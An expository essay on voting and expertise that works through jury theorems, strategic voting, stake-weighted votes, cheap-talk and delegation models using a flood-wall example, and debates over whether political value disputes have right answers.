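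In 1986, Nicholas Miller extended Condorcet's jury theorem to voters with different interests. As Berndt Rasmussen (2013) presents the result in *Democracy and the Common Good*, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of recognizing her own interest, and voters err independently. The group succeeds if it picks the option that is better for most of its members, and its chance of success rises toward certainty as the group grows. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2016) later connected Goldman's account to a jury theorem of this kind.

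Suppose that option A is better for 61 of 101 voters and option B is better for the other 40. Each voter has a 70 percent chance of recognizing which option is better for her. On average, A receives 42.7 votes from people it is better for and 12 from people who wrongly think it is better for them, for a total of 54.7. The standard deviation is about 4.6 votes, so A gets the 51 votes needed to win about 82 percent of the time.

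The average share of votes for A follows a simple formula:

½ + 2 × (m − ½) × (e − ½)

Here m is the proportion of voters for whom A is better, and e is the chance that a voter recognizes which option is better for her. If m is 0.604 and e is 0.7, A's expected share of the vote is 0.542. That share falls to one half if the two sides are equally large or if everyone is guessing, so a vote is a poor guide to the majority's interest when either condition is nearly met.

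Now suppose the town leaves the decision to one expert who knows everything about both options. She chooses by her own values, which are like those of a voter drawn at random. She picks A if she resembles one of the 61 and B if she resembles one of the 40, so she picks A about 60 percent of the time. Her knowledge helps, since a single ordinary voter would pick A only 54 percent of the time. But the crowd, though badly informed, is still much more likely than she is to choose what is better for most people.

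| Chance of recognizing one's own better option (%) | Majority of 101 picks A (%) | Majority of 1,001 picks A (%) | Expert with randomly drawn values picks A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 58 | 75 | 60 |
| 65 | 74 | 98 | 60 |
| 70 | 82 | more than 99 | 60 |
| 80 | 94 | more than 99 | 60 |

In the larger electorate in the table, 605 voters are better off with A. The expert beats the smaller electorate only if its voters have a recognition rate below about 56 percent, which is little better than guessing. Her score never changes, because more knowledge cannot make her values more typical. If she instead tells the voters what she knows, and this raises their recognition rate from 70 to 80 percent, the group of 101 picks A 94 percent of the time, up from 82 percent.

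More experts would help if their values were as varied as the public's. A majority of 25 perfectly informed experts with independently drawn values would pick A about 86 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 101 ordinary voters. This is a reason to inform a representative sample of people. A panel drawn mostly from the smaller side would usually pick B, however much its members knew.

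The result changes again if the town asks the expert to set her own values aside and find the option that most residents would want if they were fully informed. If she knows what each option would do and whom it would benefit, she picks A every time. Each option scores one point for each resident it would serve better, so her answer is right or wrong regardless of her own preferences. The town could therefore compare a less than perfect expert's accuracy with that of the vote. If she found the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the town would do slightly better to vote.

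Rating the voters by this measure too would be a mistake. Berndt Rasmussen distinguishes a voter's competence at finding what serves her own ends from her competence at finding what serves the majority. The 40 voters who are better off with B recognize their own interest 70 percent of the time, so they vote for the majority's option only 30 percent of the time. If one of them learned to recognize her own interest every time, her competence by the majority's measure would fall to zero. The log-odds formula would count the 40 voters' votes for B as votes for A, just as it would reverse the votes of the smaller bloc in the council divided over taxes and services. The group would then pick A more than 99.9 percent of the time, but only by using the minority's votes against the minority's own interests.

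The right answer for the group also depends on who belongs to it. In 2006, the City of Stockholm held a referendum on making a congestion tax permanent, and about 53 percent of valid votes were in favor. Many people in the surrounding municipalities drove into the city and thought they should have a say, and 14 municipalities held votes of their own. Berndt Rasmussen reports that adding these votes to the city's would have produced a majority of about 52.5 percent against the tax. A traffic engineer could estimate how the tax would affect each of these people, but could not determine from those estimates whose votes should count.

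### When voters expect to disagree

Miller's result holds only if people vote for whichever option seems better for them. They may have reason to vote differently if their interests agree in some circumstances and conflict in others.

Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models an election between two candidates, A and B. Everyone knows the candidates' ideologies, but nobody is sure how able they are. Each voter is equally likely to share A's ideology or B's. If one candidate is far more able, all voters are better off with that candidate. If the two are about equally able, each voter is better off with the one whose ideology she shares.

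In one version of the model, a number between 0 and 1 represents how able B is compared with A. Every value is equally likely, and 0.5 means they are equally able. People on A's side are better off with B only if the number is above 0.7, and people on B's side are better off with A only if it is below 0.3. So one candidate is better for everyone in 60 percent of cases.

Each voter gets one private clue, which points to B with a probability equal to the number. A single vote matters only when the others are tied. If everyone followed their clues, a tie would mean that the clues were evenly split and the candidates were probably about equally able, so a voter would rather follow her ideology. In a large electorate, voters therefore would not all keep following their clues. If everyone votes by ideology instead, a voter learns nothing about ability from a tie and has only her own clue. A clue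 in favor of B raises her estimate of the number from 0.5 to about 0.67, which is not enough to make her switch if she is on A's side.

Odora proves that when the chance of disagreement is at least one in three, voting by ideology is the only stable outcome in which voters in equivalent positions behave alike. The candidate with more ideological supporters then wins, and even a candidate who is better for everyone wins only half the time. When disagreement is less likely, some voters use their clues, but they do so less as the electorate grows.

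Like McMurray's model of abstention, Odora's assumes that voters think about what a tie would mean. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, reach a related result for voters who coordinate with people on their own side. Their example is a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Tenants want the tax if it will lower rents and landlords want it if it will raise them, so the two groups disagree whatever effect it has. The aim is to reach the decision most residents would support if they knew the tax's effect.

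Suppose there are 61 tenants and 40 landlords, and the tax would lower rents. Each resident has a 60 percent chance of suspecting this, a probability taken from one of Deng and colleagues' illustrations. If everyone votes on their own hunch, the tax gets about 53 of the 101 votes on average, 37 from tenants and 16 from landlords who have misjudged it. Now suppose the landlords agree to vote against the tax regardless of their hunches. It gets only about 37 votes and fails, although most residents would want it if they knew what it did. The landlords risk little by doing this, because people in the illustration are better at recognizing a tax that would raise rents, so the tenants would probably defeat such a tax anyway.

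The tenants could respond by voting for the tax even when they have some doubts, but the landlords could then exploit this by all voting for it. With these probabilities and a large electorate, the tenants can withstand both tactics only if they make up at least about 72 percent of the voters. Deng and colleagues prove that majority voting has a threshold of this kind, and they design a procedure that sometimes works with a smaller majority. But when the two sides are nearly equal in size, no procedure that meets the paper's fairly mild conditions can reliably produce the informed majority's decision.

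A public finding would solve both problems if everyone believed it. If residents knew that the tax would lower rents, 61 tenants would vote for it and 40 landlords against it. If voters knew that one candidate was far more able, they would all vote for that candidate. An expert's knowledge can therefore be especially valuable to people who want different things. It is harder to say whether they should believe an expert who has a stake in the result, and the landlords would have a motive to hire one.

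### How much people care

The measure in the 101-voter example gives every resident one point, however much she stands to gain or lose. Suppose that each of the 61 would gain one unit from A and each of the 40 would gain two units from B. A would then produce 61 units in total and B 80. B is better by total gain, but the majority still picks A 82 percent of the time. Informing the voters makes the result worse, because they then choose A more reliably. The expert who finds out what most residents would want if they were informed chooses A every time.

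Berndt Rasmussen describes a pub that lets its customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in exchange for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of the customers desperately want football, another third strongly object to paying for entry, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two-thirds slightly prefer the opposite. The majority wins all three votes, so the pub shows golf, charges for entry and allows smoking, and nobody comes. All the customers knew what they wanted and voted for it. May's theorem does not rule out this outcome, because its voters can register which option they prefer but not how strongly.

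She proposes giving people votes in proportion to their stakes. If they vote for what is better for them and the weights are accurate, the option with the larger total benefit wins. In the 101-voter example, the 40 would get two votes each. Even if everyone recognized their own interest only 70 percent of the time, B would win about 71 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent under equal votes. This is a serious argument for dropping anonymity, but the extra votes would go to the people with the most at stake, who may know no more than anyone else, and not to experts such as a surgeon voting on somebody else's operation.

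Experts might help set the weights, because people asked to report their own stakes can exaggerate. Berndt Rasmussen suggests that social scientists could estimate how a policy typically affects groups such as the unemployed or small business owners. That would give experts a new kind of power, since whoever sets the weights can decide a close vote.

In 2016, the economist Marcus Pivato proved a theorem about how groups can come close to the choice with the greatest total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it as a jury theorem in which each option has a degree of value for each person, and the correct option for the group is the one with the highest sum. Adding up these values requires a scale for comparing one person's gain with another's. Arrow thought there was no such scale, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning." If he was right,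 the totals of 61 and 80 are meaningless too. His view is hard to accept in extreme cases, since hardly anyone doubts that an asthma attack is worse than missing a golf tournament. But most political disputes involve less obvious comparisons, and people who disagree about the policy may also disagree about the scale.

### Different questions on the same ballot

Even if everyone's stakes are equal, some voters may be asking what is best for themselves and others what is best for everyone. In 1994, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave an example of how badly this can turn out, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells.

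Option A benefits 40 percent of voters and option B benefits the other 60 percent. In both groups, 80 percent think that B serves the common good and 20 percent think that A does. Those who benefit from A all vote out of self-interest, and those who benefit from B all vote for the option they think serves the common good. A gets the votes of the whole 40 percent plus a fifth of the other 60 percent, for a total of 52 percent. It wins although it benefits only a minority and only a fifth of voters think it serves the common good.

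Berndt Rasmussen replies that mistakes cause the problem, not mixed motives. If the common good is whatever serves most people's interests, as Wolff assumes, the people who believe A serves it are wrong. Without their mistake, B would win by 60 to 40. She adds that A can also win when everyone votes out of self-interest, if a fifth of the people who would benefit from B wrongly think A is better for them.

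She is right that Wolff's result requires a mistake, but it also requires a mixture of motives among the voters. If everyone in his example kept the same beliefs but voted out of self-interest, B would win by 60 to 40. If they all voted for what they think is the common good, B would win by 80 to 20. With those beliefs, A wins only when motives are mixed. Her second example gets the same total only by adding a new mistake, about people's own interests.

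Real voters' motives are at least as varied as those in Wolff's example. *Voter Motivation* (2022) distinguishes people who vote for a candidate's policies, people who vote for whoever they think will produce the best results, and people who vote for a candidate connected to their social group. In *A defence of mixed motivations in democratic elections*, Ottonelli (2025) argues that such variety often makes elections fairer and better at finding good outcomes. Wolff's example does not rule this out, since it shows only that a mixture of motives can fail. It also depends on everyone on one side being selfish and everyone on the other being public-spirited.

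The mixture also makes it hard to say who voted well. Most of the people who voted for A in Wolff's example correctly believed that B was for the common good, but they voted for A because it was better for them. Someone who read their votes as judgments about the common good would count them as mistaken and might conclude that they needed an expert's guidance, even though they already knew what the expert would have told them.

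One response is to get everyone to answer the same question. *Unveiling the Vote* contrasts the ideal of voting by preference with the ideal of voting by judgment. It argues that the judgment ideal would have good prospects if ballots were no longer secret, provided this did not expose voters to bribery, blackmail or intimidation. That condition is demanding, since a tenant in the housing-tax example might have to vote in front of her landlord.

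## How far can an expert's values differ before the advice stops helping?

Tenants who want to know whether a housing tax would lower rents could ask an expert, but experts usually have their own view of what should happen. An expert whose values differ slightly from the tenants' can still help them. Economists use a simple model of advice and delegation to work out how large a difference a group can tolerate.

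### The council and the hydrologist

Suppose a town council must decide how high to build a flood wall. As far as its members can tell, the worst flood is equally likely to reach any height between 0 and 1 meter.

The members also have different values. Some would accept a little flooding to save money and keep their view of the river, while others want a margin of safety. They would disagree even if they all knew how high the flood would be. The median member, who has as many colleagues wanting a higher wall as a lower one, wants the wall to be exactly as high as the flood. Every member prefers walls closer to her own ideal height, so the median member's choice beats any other height in a majority vote, and a cycle like the one among Ana, Ben and Cleo can't arise.

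A hydrologist knows exactly how high the flood will be. She cares more about safety than the median member does, and wants the wall to be b meters higher than the flood. b measures a difference in values, not a mistake. The loss from a decision is the squared difference in height between the wall the town builds and the wall the median member would want if they knew the facts, so missing by 20 centimeters is four times as bad as missing by 10.

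If the council ignores the hydrologist, its best guess is half a meter, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the council lets her decide, the wall is always b meters too high for the median member, and the loss is b². With b = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss from guessing. With b = 0.27 it is 0.073, slightly better than guessing. With b = 0.3 it is 0.090, so the council does better to guess with almost no knowledge of the flood than to defer to a hydrologist who knows everything about it.

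The two losses are equal when b is about 0.289, which is the standard deviation of the flood's height. Under other patterns of uncertainty too, a group gains by letting a fully informed expert decide if her values would move the decision by less than the group's typical error without her.

A group that learns more should therefore accept less difference between its values and an expert's. If a survey shows that the flood will be between 0.4 and 0.6 meters, the loss from guessing falls to about 0.003. Handing the decision to the hydrologist with b = 0.1 would roughly triple that loss.

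If the expert also makes errors of typical size s, the loss becomes b² + s². A consultant whose values differ by 0.05 but who typically misjudges the flood by 0.2 would produce a loss of 0.043, while one with a difference of 0.15 and a typical error of 0.05 would produce a loss of 0.025. The "ally principle" in political science is that leaders should give more authority to people who share their preferences. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) cites earlier work arguing that this principle can fail when advisers differ in competence, as it does in this example.

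The loss so far is the median member's, and other members may fare differently. Suppose the council has five members, who want the wall to differ from the flood's height by −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 meters. With b = 0.1, all five do better if the hydrologist decides than if the council builds a half-meter wall. Even the member who wants the lowest wall gains more from the hydrologist's knowledge than he loses from her caution. With b = 0.27, the two members who want a lower wall than the median member does lose if the hydrologist decides, but the other three outvote them. With b = 0.3, only the two who want a higher wall than the median member does still gain, so the council votes to keep the decision.

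### Why advice becomes vague

The council could instead ask the hydrologist for an estimate that it can't check, and then decide for itself. Suppose b = 0.1 and the flood will reach 0.5 meters. If the council believed her, she would say 0.6 to get the wall she wants. A council that knows her values would subtract 0.1 from her figure, but she would then have a reason to add more, so she can't make an exact figure believable even when it is true.

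But the council can believe a rougher statement. Suppose she says only whether the flood will be below or above 0.3 meters. The council builds a wall of 0.15 meters if she says "below" and 0.65 meters if she says "above," since those are the midpoints of the two ranges. If the flood will be 0.25 meters, she wants a wall of 0.35 meters. Telling the truth gets her a wall 0.20 meters lower than she wants, and lying would get her one 0.30 meters higher, so she tells the truth. If the flood will be exactly 0.3 meters, she wants a wall of 0.4 meters, which is equally far from both heights, so she doesn't mind which answer she gives.

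That last condition determines how precise her advice can be. At the boundary between two neighboring ranges, the wall she wants must lie halfway between the two walls the council would build. The upper range must therefore be longer than the lower one by 4b. With two ranges on a scale of length 1, the lower one has length

½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the lower range has length 0.3. A third range would not fit, because the second would have to be 0.4 longer than the first and the third 0.8 longer, which together exceed the whole scale. With b = 0.01, seven ranges fit. As b rises toward ¼, the lower of the two ranges shrinks to nothing, and once b reaches ¼ the expert can say nothing believable about the flood.

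If her advice divides the scale into n ranges, the average loss is

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

When the expert's values differ from the council's by b = 0.1 and her advice distinguishes two ranges, the council's loss is 0.031. That is less than half the 0.083 it would lose by guessing, but about three times what it would lose by letting her decide. When b = 0.27, the council learns nothing from her advice, so its loss stays at 0.083.

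Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that under fairly general assumptions, an expert whose advice can't be verified in effect reports only which range the fact lies in. This holds in every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, corrected errors in the original proof of one theorem, which still stands. The figures above also assume that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. They could do worse, because a council that expects to hear nothing useful will disregard whatever she says, and she then has no reason to make her advice informative.

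### Keeping the decision or giving it away

If the council delegates the decision to the hydrologist, the town uses everything she knows, but every wall is b higher than the median member wants. If she only advises, the council corrects for her caution, so its walls are the right height on average, but most of her information is lost.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared taking an expert's advice with delegating the decision to her, and found that delegation is better unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the flood example, when the expert can make two believable statements, the loss is b² + 1/48 with advice and b² with delegation, so delegation reduces the loss by 1/48, or about 0.021. Delegation is also better when she can make more than two. The council should therefore let her decide whenever her advice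 would help, and also when b is between 0.25 and 0.289, where her advice is useless but her decisions are still better than guessing.

This result challenges the view that experts should be "on tap, not on top," but it depends on the council really giving up the decision. Suppose b = 0.1 and the hydrologist orders a wall of 0.6 meters. The council can work out that the flood will be 0.5 meters, and would like to cut the wall to that height. If she expects this, her order is only advice, and she will stop choosing the height that reveals what she knows. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

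The council can do better than either option if it lets her choose any wall height up to a ceiling of 1 − b. With b = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7 meters. She builds 0.3 meters too high when the flood will be below 0.4 meters, and she builds to the ceiling when it will be higher. The average loss is 0.054, compared with 0.090 when she can choose any height. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this kind of limited discretion in 1984. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that in this model no other binding procedure is better for the decision-maker, even one that makes some choices at random.

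| The hydrologist wants the wall higher by (meters) | Council ignores her | She advises | She decides | She decides under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

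How far an expert's values can differ before she stops being useful depends on how much control the council gives her. In this model, the limit on b is 0.25 if she only gives advice, 0.289 if she has full control and 0.5 if she has control under the best ceiling. A council that wants to use an expert whose values it doesn't share can gain more by limiting her options than by keeping the last word.

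Courts limit juries in a similar way. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) describe jurors who would rather reach some verdict than none. When the evidence for a serious charge is unclear, these jurors may compromise by convicting on a lesser one. Judges therefore instruct jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offense. This instruction removes a middle option as well as limiting the extremes. Anesi and Seidmann found that removing some middle options is often best when the unknown fact can take only a few values.

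### Help from a third party

Dessein found that it is sometimes best to give the decision to someone whose values lie between those of the expert and the decision-maker, and who can therefore learn more from the expert. With b = 0.3, the council could let the height of the flood wall be set by an engineer who wants it 0.15 meters higher than the median member does. The hydrologist differs from him by only 0.15 meters, so she can credibly tell him something about the flood. The resulting loss is about 0.066, even though her direct advice to the council would be worthless and her own decisions would be worse than guessing.

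A neutral mediator with no power to decide can also help, by making the message less reliable. Goltsman and colleagues calculated the lowest loss that any mediator could achieve. For b = 0.3, the mediator can reach it by privately asking the hydrologist whether the flood will exceed 0.13 meters. If she says no, he recommends a wall of 0.30 meters. If she says yes, he recommends 0.57 meters about 87 percent of the time and 0.30 meters otherwise.

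Without the random element, a council that heard "no" would build a wall of only about 0.07 meters, and the hydrologist would lie to avoid this. With it, the council sometimes gets a recommendation of 0.30 meters when the flood will be high. The average flood across all cases with that recommendation is exactly 0.30 meters, so the council is willing to follow it. The hydrologist is now willing to answer "no" when it is true, because a wall of 0.30 meters is closer to what she wants than one of 0.57. The loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

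Whenever b is above ¼, a mediator of this kind works better than letting her decide. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* applies the idea to a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the senior official leans the opposite way from the junior, he may, for his own reasons, garble the message in a way that helps the minister. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating, contrary to Dessein's result.

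Long conversations can have some of the same effect. Goltsman and colleagues report that several rounds of discussion can convey information even when b is somewhat above ¼, so the ¼ limit applies only to a single message.

### Facts that the council can check

All of this vagueness arises because the council can't check what the hydrologist says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of unverifiable advice with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each introduced in 1981, in which experts can withhold information but can't lie.

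Suppose the hydrologist can prove the flood's height by showing her measurements, and the council knows she has them. She might try to stay silent when the flood will be low. With b = 0.3, if the council responded to silence by building half a meter, she would stay silent exactly when the flood would be below half a meter. The average flood in those cases would be 0.25 meters, so the council should build only that high. She would then stay silent only for floods below 0.25 meters, and the council should build 0.125. Repeating this reasoning reduces the council's response to silence to no wall at all, so she does best to show her measurements whatever they are.

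The council's loss is zero for any value of b, so a verifiable finding keeps its full value however much the expert's aims differ from the group's. This supports the moderate view of expertise, provided the finding itself is free of value judgments.

The result also requires the council to know what evidence the consultant could have shown it. If she might not have taken any measurements, the council can't tell whether she is silent because she has none or because she is withholding a low figure. And a consultant with a hundred studies can show the council ten genuine ones that all support the same conclusion.

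### Two experts, or one with unknown values

If the council can't check the facts, it might consult another expert. Suppose the hydrologist has b = 0.2, and a conservationist who also knows the flood's height wants the wall 0.2 meters lower than the median member does. The two experts write down their figures for the flood's height at the same time. If the figures match, the council builds the wall to that height. If the hydrologist's figure is higher, the council punishes both experts by building no wall when her figure is at least 0.4 meters, and a one-meter wall when it is less. If the conservationist's figure is higher, the council builds the wall to a height between the two.

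If the council threatens to build nothing when the two experts' reports differ, neither expert can gain by lying while the other is honest. For a flood of 0.5 meters, the conservationist would like a 0.3-meter wall, but reporting 0.3 would get him no wall, which is worse for him than the 0.5-meter wall he would get by telling the truth. The council learns the exact height, while either expert alone would have left it with a loss of 0.061. But the threat is hard to believe, because a council that hears 0.5 from one expert and 0.3 from the other has no good reason to build nothing.

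Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied experts who speak one after the other, so that the second can respond to the first. With only one round, the decision-maker never learns everything the experts know. Consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. When they are opposed, a debate with a chance for rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything they know. Unlike the voters in the jury theorem, these experts already know the facts, and a colleague with the same leaning gives neither of them a new reason to be honest.

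Adding an adviser can make an existing one less honest. The hydrologist with b = 0.1 tells the truth about a flood of 0.25 meters because a lie would push the wall too far. If the council already had good information from another source, a lie would push the wall less, and the hydrologist would be more tempted to tell it. In the model by Park and Squintani, a political leader chooses between a loyal adviser and a better-informed one whose views are further from hers. As the better-informed adviser's views move away from hers, the leader may first have to dismiss the loyal adviser to keep the better-informed one honest. If those views move further still, she replaces the better-informed adviser with the loyal one.

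So far the council has known what its experts want. Now suppose it consults a hydrologist from another town who is equally likely to want the wall 0.3 meters higher or 0.3 meters lower than the median member does. She tells the council that the flood will be "high" or "low," and it builds a wall of 0.66 meters if she says "high" and 0.34 meters if she says "low." If she wants a higher wall than the median member, she says "high" whenever the flood will exceed 0.2 meters, but if she wants a lower one, she says it only when the flood will exceed 0.8 meters.

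The council's average loss is 0.058, which is lower than if it ignored her. Letting her decide would lead to a loss of 0.090 whichever way she leans. Her advice would become useless if the council found out which way she leans. The uncertainty helps because, when she says "high", she might be someone who would say it only about a serious flood. In *Communication Breakdown* (2010), Rush, Smirnov and Wait added uncertainty about the expert's leaning to Sobel and Crawford's model and found that asking for advice can then be better than delegation, contrary to Dessein's result.

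A related finding comes from Park and Squintani's model, in which an adviser whose views are uncertain may be better at getting honest information from other people than one whose views are known. A leader may therefore do best to let the first adviser decide, even though she expects his views to be further from hers than the second adviser's. Park and Squintani connect this finding to civil servants who keep their political views private.

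### An expert who knows less

The hydrologist's precise knowledge is part of why the council can't believe her. Suppose a surveyor has the same values, with b = 0.2, but can tell only whether the flood will be above or below half a meter. If he says "below," the council builds a wall of 0.25 meters, and if he says "above," it builds one of 0.75. If he knows the flood will be below half a meter, he expects it to be about 0.25 meters and wants a wall of 0.45. He tells the truth because 0.45 is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75.

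The surveyor's advice leaves the council with a loss of 0.021, less than the loss from the hydrologist's advice (0.061), her unrestricted decisions (0.040) or her decisions under the best ceiling (0.029). When the hydrologist knows that the flood will be 0.45 meters, she gains by saying "above," but the surveyor can't tell when exaggerating would help.

Anesi and Seidmann found something similar for delegation. When there are at least four possible facts and the gap between the agent's values and the decision-maker's is neither very small nor very large, the decision-maker does better with some agent who can't tell certain facts apart than with a full expert who has the same values as that agent. They suggest that a defense attorney who must report a client's planned perjury may have a reason to avoid overly detailed questions, and that this can benefit both sides.

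Experts also choose what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, consider an expert who can investigate what would be best for himself and what would be best for the decision-maker. If he has the power to decide, he finds out what he would like and does it. If he only advises, the decision-maker will discount advice based on such research, so he has a reason to study matters useful to both. When this leads him to gather information equally useful to both, advice is better than delegation. The hydrologist in the model already knows the flood's height, so the model leaves out this advantage of the decision-maker keeping the decision.

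### One kind of decision or every kind

A council that is happy with its flood wall might consider putting the hydrologist in charge of roads and schools as well. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how much agreement this would require. The paper is about delegating decisions to AI systems, but its results apply to any agent with consistent beliefs and aims.

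Suppose Alice is thinking of letting Bob decide for her, and they share the same values. In earlier work, Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts his expectations. This means that, for any quantity and any amount, if she learned that Bob expects the quantity to be at least that amount, she would expect that too.

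Herrmann and colleagues then allowed Bob's values to differ from Alice's. They proved that she should be willing to hand over every decision to him only if he shares every preference between options that she would have once she knew what he believes and wants. The theorem assumes that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and aims, and that the list of possible decisions is rich enough to include combinations of other options.

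One of their examples shows why the length of the list matters. Alice and Bob have the same values, and Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Bob always puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. Alice thinks he is much too cautious, because she is sure it will rain if he says 60 and stay dry if he says 40.

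Both would buy the ticket anyway if it cost less than 40 cents, and neither would if it cost more than 60 cents. Between those prices, Bob buys it exactly when it is going to rain. So whatever the price, Alice loses nothing by letting him decide, and she sometimes gains. But they don't fully agree. If the ticket costs 90 cents and Bob says 60 percent, he will turn it down, while Alice would want to buy it if she had heard him.

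Now suppose there is a new ticket that also costs 90 cents but is void and fully refunded unless Bob says 60 percent. Alice would buy it without hearing from him, because she thinks it can only win. Bob would turn it down, so she should make this decision herself. The proof of the theorem uses the same construction. If any disagreement would remain after Alice learned what Bob thinks, a rich enough list of decisions includes one in which that disagreement leaves her worse off.

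The town council gains by letting the hydrologist make the single decision about the flood wall as long as b is below 0.289. But suppose it is considering handing over a whole list of decisions. In one of them, everyone knows that a flood will reach 0.50 meters, and the only options are walls of 0.50 and 0.51 meters. The council would want the lower wall, but a hydrologist with b = 0.01 would pick the higher one. If the list includes decisions like this, the council shouldn't hand over all of them to a hydrologist whose values differ at all from its own.

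The theorem sets a very strict test, since a single bad decision is enough to fail it, even if the decision is rare and the harm is tiny. Herrmann and colleagues also consider the average result over the decisions an agent is likely to face. The hydrologist with b = 0.1 improves the council's result by 0.073 on each flood wall. If her values differ by 0.4 on roads, measured on the same scale and with the same uncertainty, she worsens the result by 0.077 on each road. If she makes equal numbers of both decisions, the council is slightly worse off than if it had never consulted her, so it should let her decide on flood walls and make the road decisions itself.

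An agent may also have options that Alice lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice can open three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can open those and two better ones. If each box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice can expect about 0.67 units on her own and 1.9 through Bob. She would still gain if he kept one unit for himself each time. Even an agent who wanted the worst for her could be worth using if his worst option were better than her best. But reach can also add options much worse than any of Alice's, and an agent with different values may choose them.

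## Do contests of values have right answers, and could anyone be an expert on them?

In the flood-wall model, the gap b between the hydrologist and the council is a difference in values, and neither is mistaken. But suppose there is a fact about how much safety a town ought to buy, and the wall ought to stand 10 centimeters higher than the flood. A hydrologist with b = 0.1 then wants the wall at the right height, and b measures the council's error. The arithmetic stays the same, but the council now has a reason to adopt her values as well as her forecast.

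Mulligan thinks that in most political disputes, perhaps all, people believe there is a right answer, even if they never say so. He would therefore handle politics as the doctors should handle their patient, by looking for the procedure most likely to find that answer.

### Arguing as if someone were wrong

Abortion is Mulligan's hardest case and the one he is most confident about. People fight over it because they have strong convictions about whether killing a fetus is objectively wrong, and they don't fight that way over matters of taste, such as pizza. He imagines God revealing the true principles of morality, including that abortion is immoral. He thinks a woman who knew this and kept campaigning for legal abortion would have no excuse. Someone might object that a just society can permit an immoral act if enough citizens want it to. Mulligan answers that people must then ask whether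 the law should permit abortion, given its morality and the public's wishes, and he thinks that question also has a right answer.

The way people argue is good evidence of what they believe but weak evidence that they are correct. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people do intend their ordinary moral claims to state objective truths, but that no such truths exist. The story about God is also circular, because it presupposes that the true principles include a verdict on abortion. God might instead reveal that the life of a fetus and a woman's control over her body are both real goods, and that there is no correct ranking of the two.

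Mulligan argues that both sides of the debate over climate policy agree people should fight climate change if it is real, and that opponents of a carbon tax reject it because they doubt climate change is real. The dispute would then be about facts, and scientists would be the best judges of it. He admits that people who accept the science still disagree about duties to future generations and about the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst marks down costs and benefits for each year they are in the future.

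That disagreement can determine the policy. Suppose everyone agrees that today's emissions will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Preventing the damage is worth about $370 billion now at a discount rate of 1 percent, but only about $7.6 billion at 5 percent. Two people who agree on every physical fact could therefore disagree about spending $100 billion on prevention. Economists can estimate how much richer future people will be, which is one reason to discount. But part of the rate may reflect a view that welfare matters less simply because it comes later, and climate models can't test that view. Mulligan replies that such disagreements complicate the question, but that it still has an answer. Even if he is right, a climatologist's training covers only some of what the answer depends on.

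Mulligan also appeals to research on voters. In work published in 1979 and 1981, the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans vote "sociotropically," meaning that they consider the condition of the country more than their own finances. This counts against what Estlund, Waldron and colleagues call the received view of democracy, on which votes express preferences and the aim is to please as many people as possible. If Kinder and Kiewiet are right, many voters are judging what is in the public interest. Mulligan infers that they share a goal. But two voters can both put the country first and still cancel out each other's votes if one thinks a good country is a rich one and the other thinks it is an equal one.

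### What agreement on "justice" provides

Mulligan replies that the shared goal in such cases can be minimal. He says people who disagree about rights, liberty and welfare all want the just policy, and that this is enough to make their dispute a joint search for the truth.

Suppose a country is voting on a tax reform. Sixty percent of voters think justice means meeting people's needs, and 40 percent think it means rewarding effort. The reform is just by the first standard and unjust by the second. If voters judge the reform correctly by their own standard 90 percent of the time, about 58 percent will vote for it.

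If justice is about need, those 58 percent are right, and average competence is 58 percent. If it is about effort, average competence is 42 percent. The jury theorem implies that a large majority vote is almost certain to be right in the first case and almost certain to be wrong in the second, even though the vote count is the same in both. On Mulligan's assumptions, agreeing on the word "justice" gives these voters a standard of correctness, and they do have a level of competence, but nobody can measure it without first deciding what justice is, which is what they disagree about.

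Mulligan accepts that people will argue over the meaning of "justice" and treats this argument as another search for the truth. He mentions criminal trials, where justice might mean convicting anyone who is more likely guilty than not, or convicting only on much stronger proof. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80 percent likely guilty should convict under the first standard and may have to acquit under the second. A forensic expert can improve the 80 percent estimate, but she can't use her science to show the jury which standard to use.

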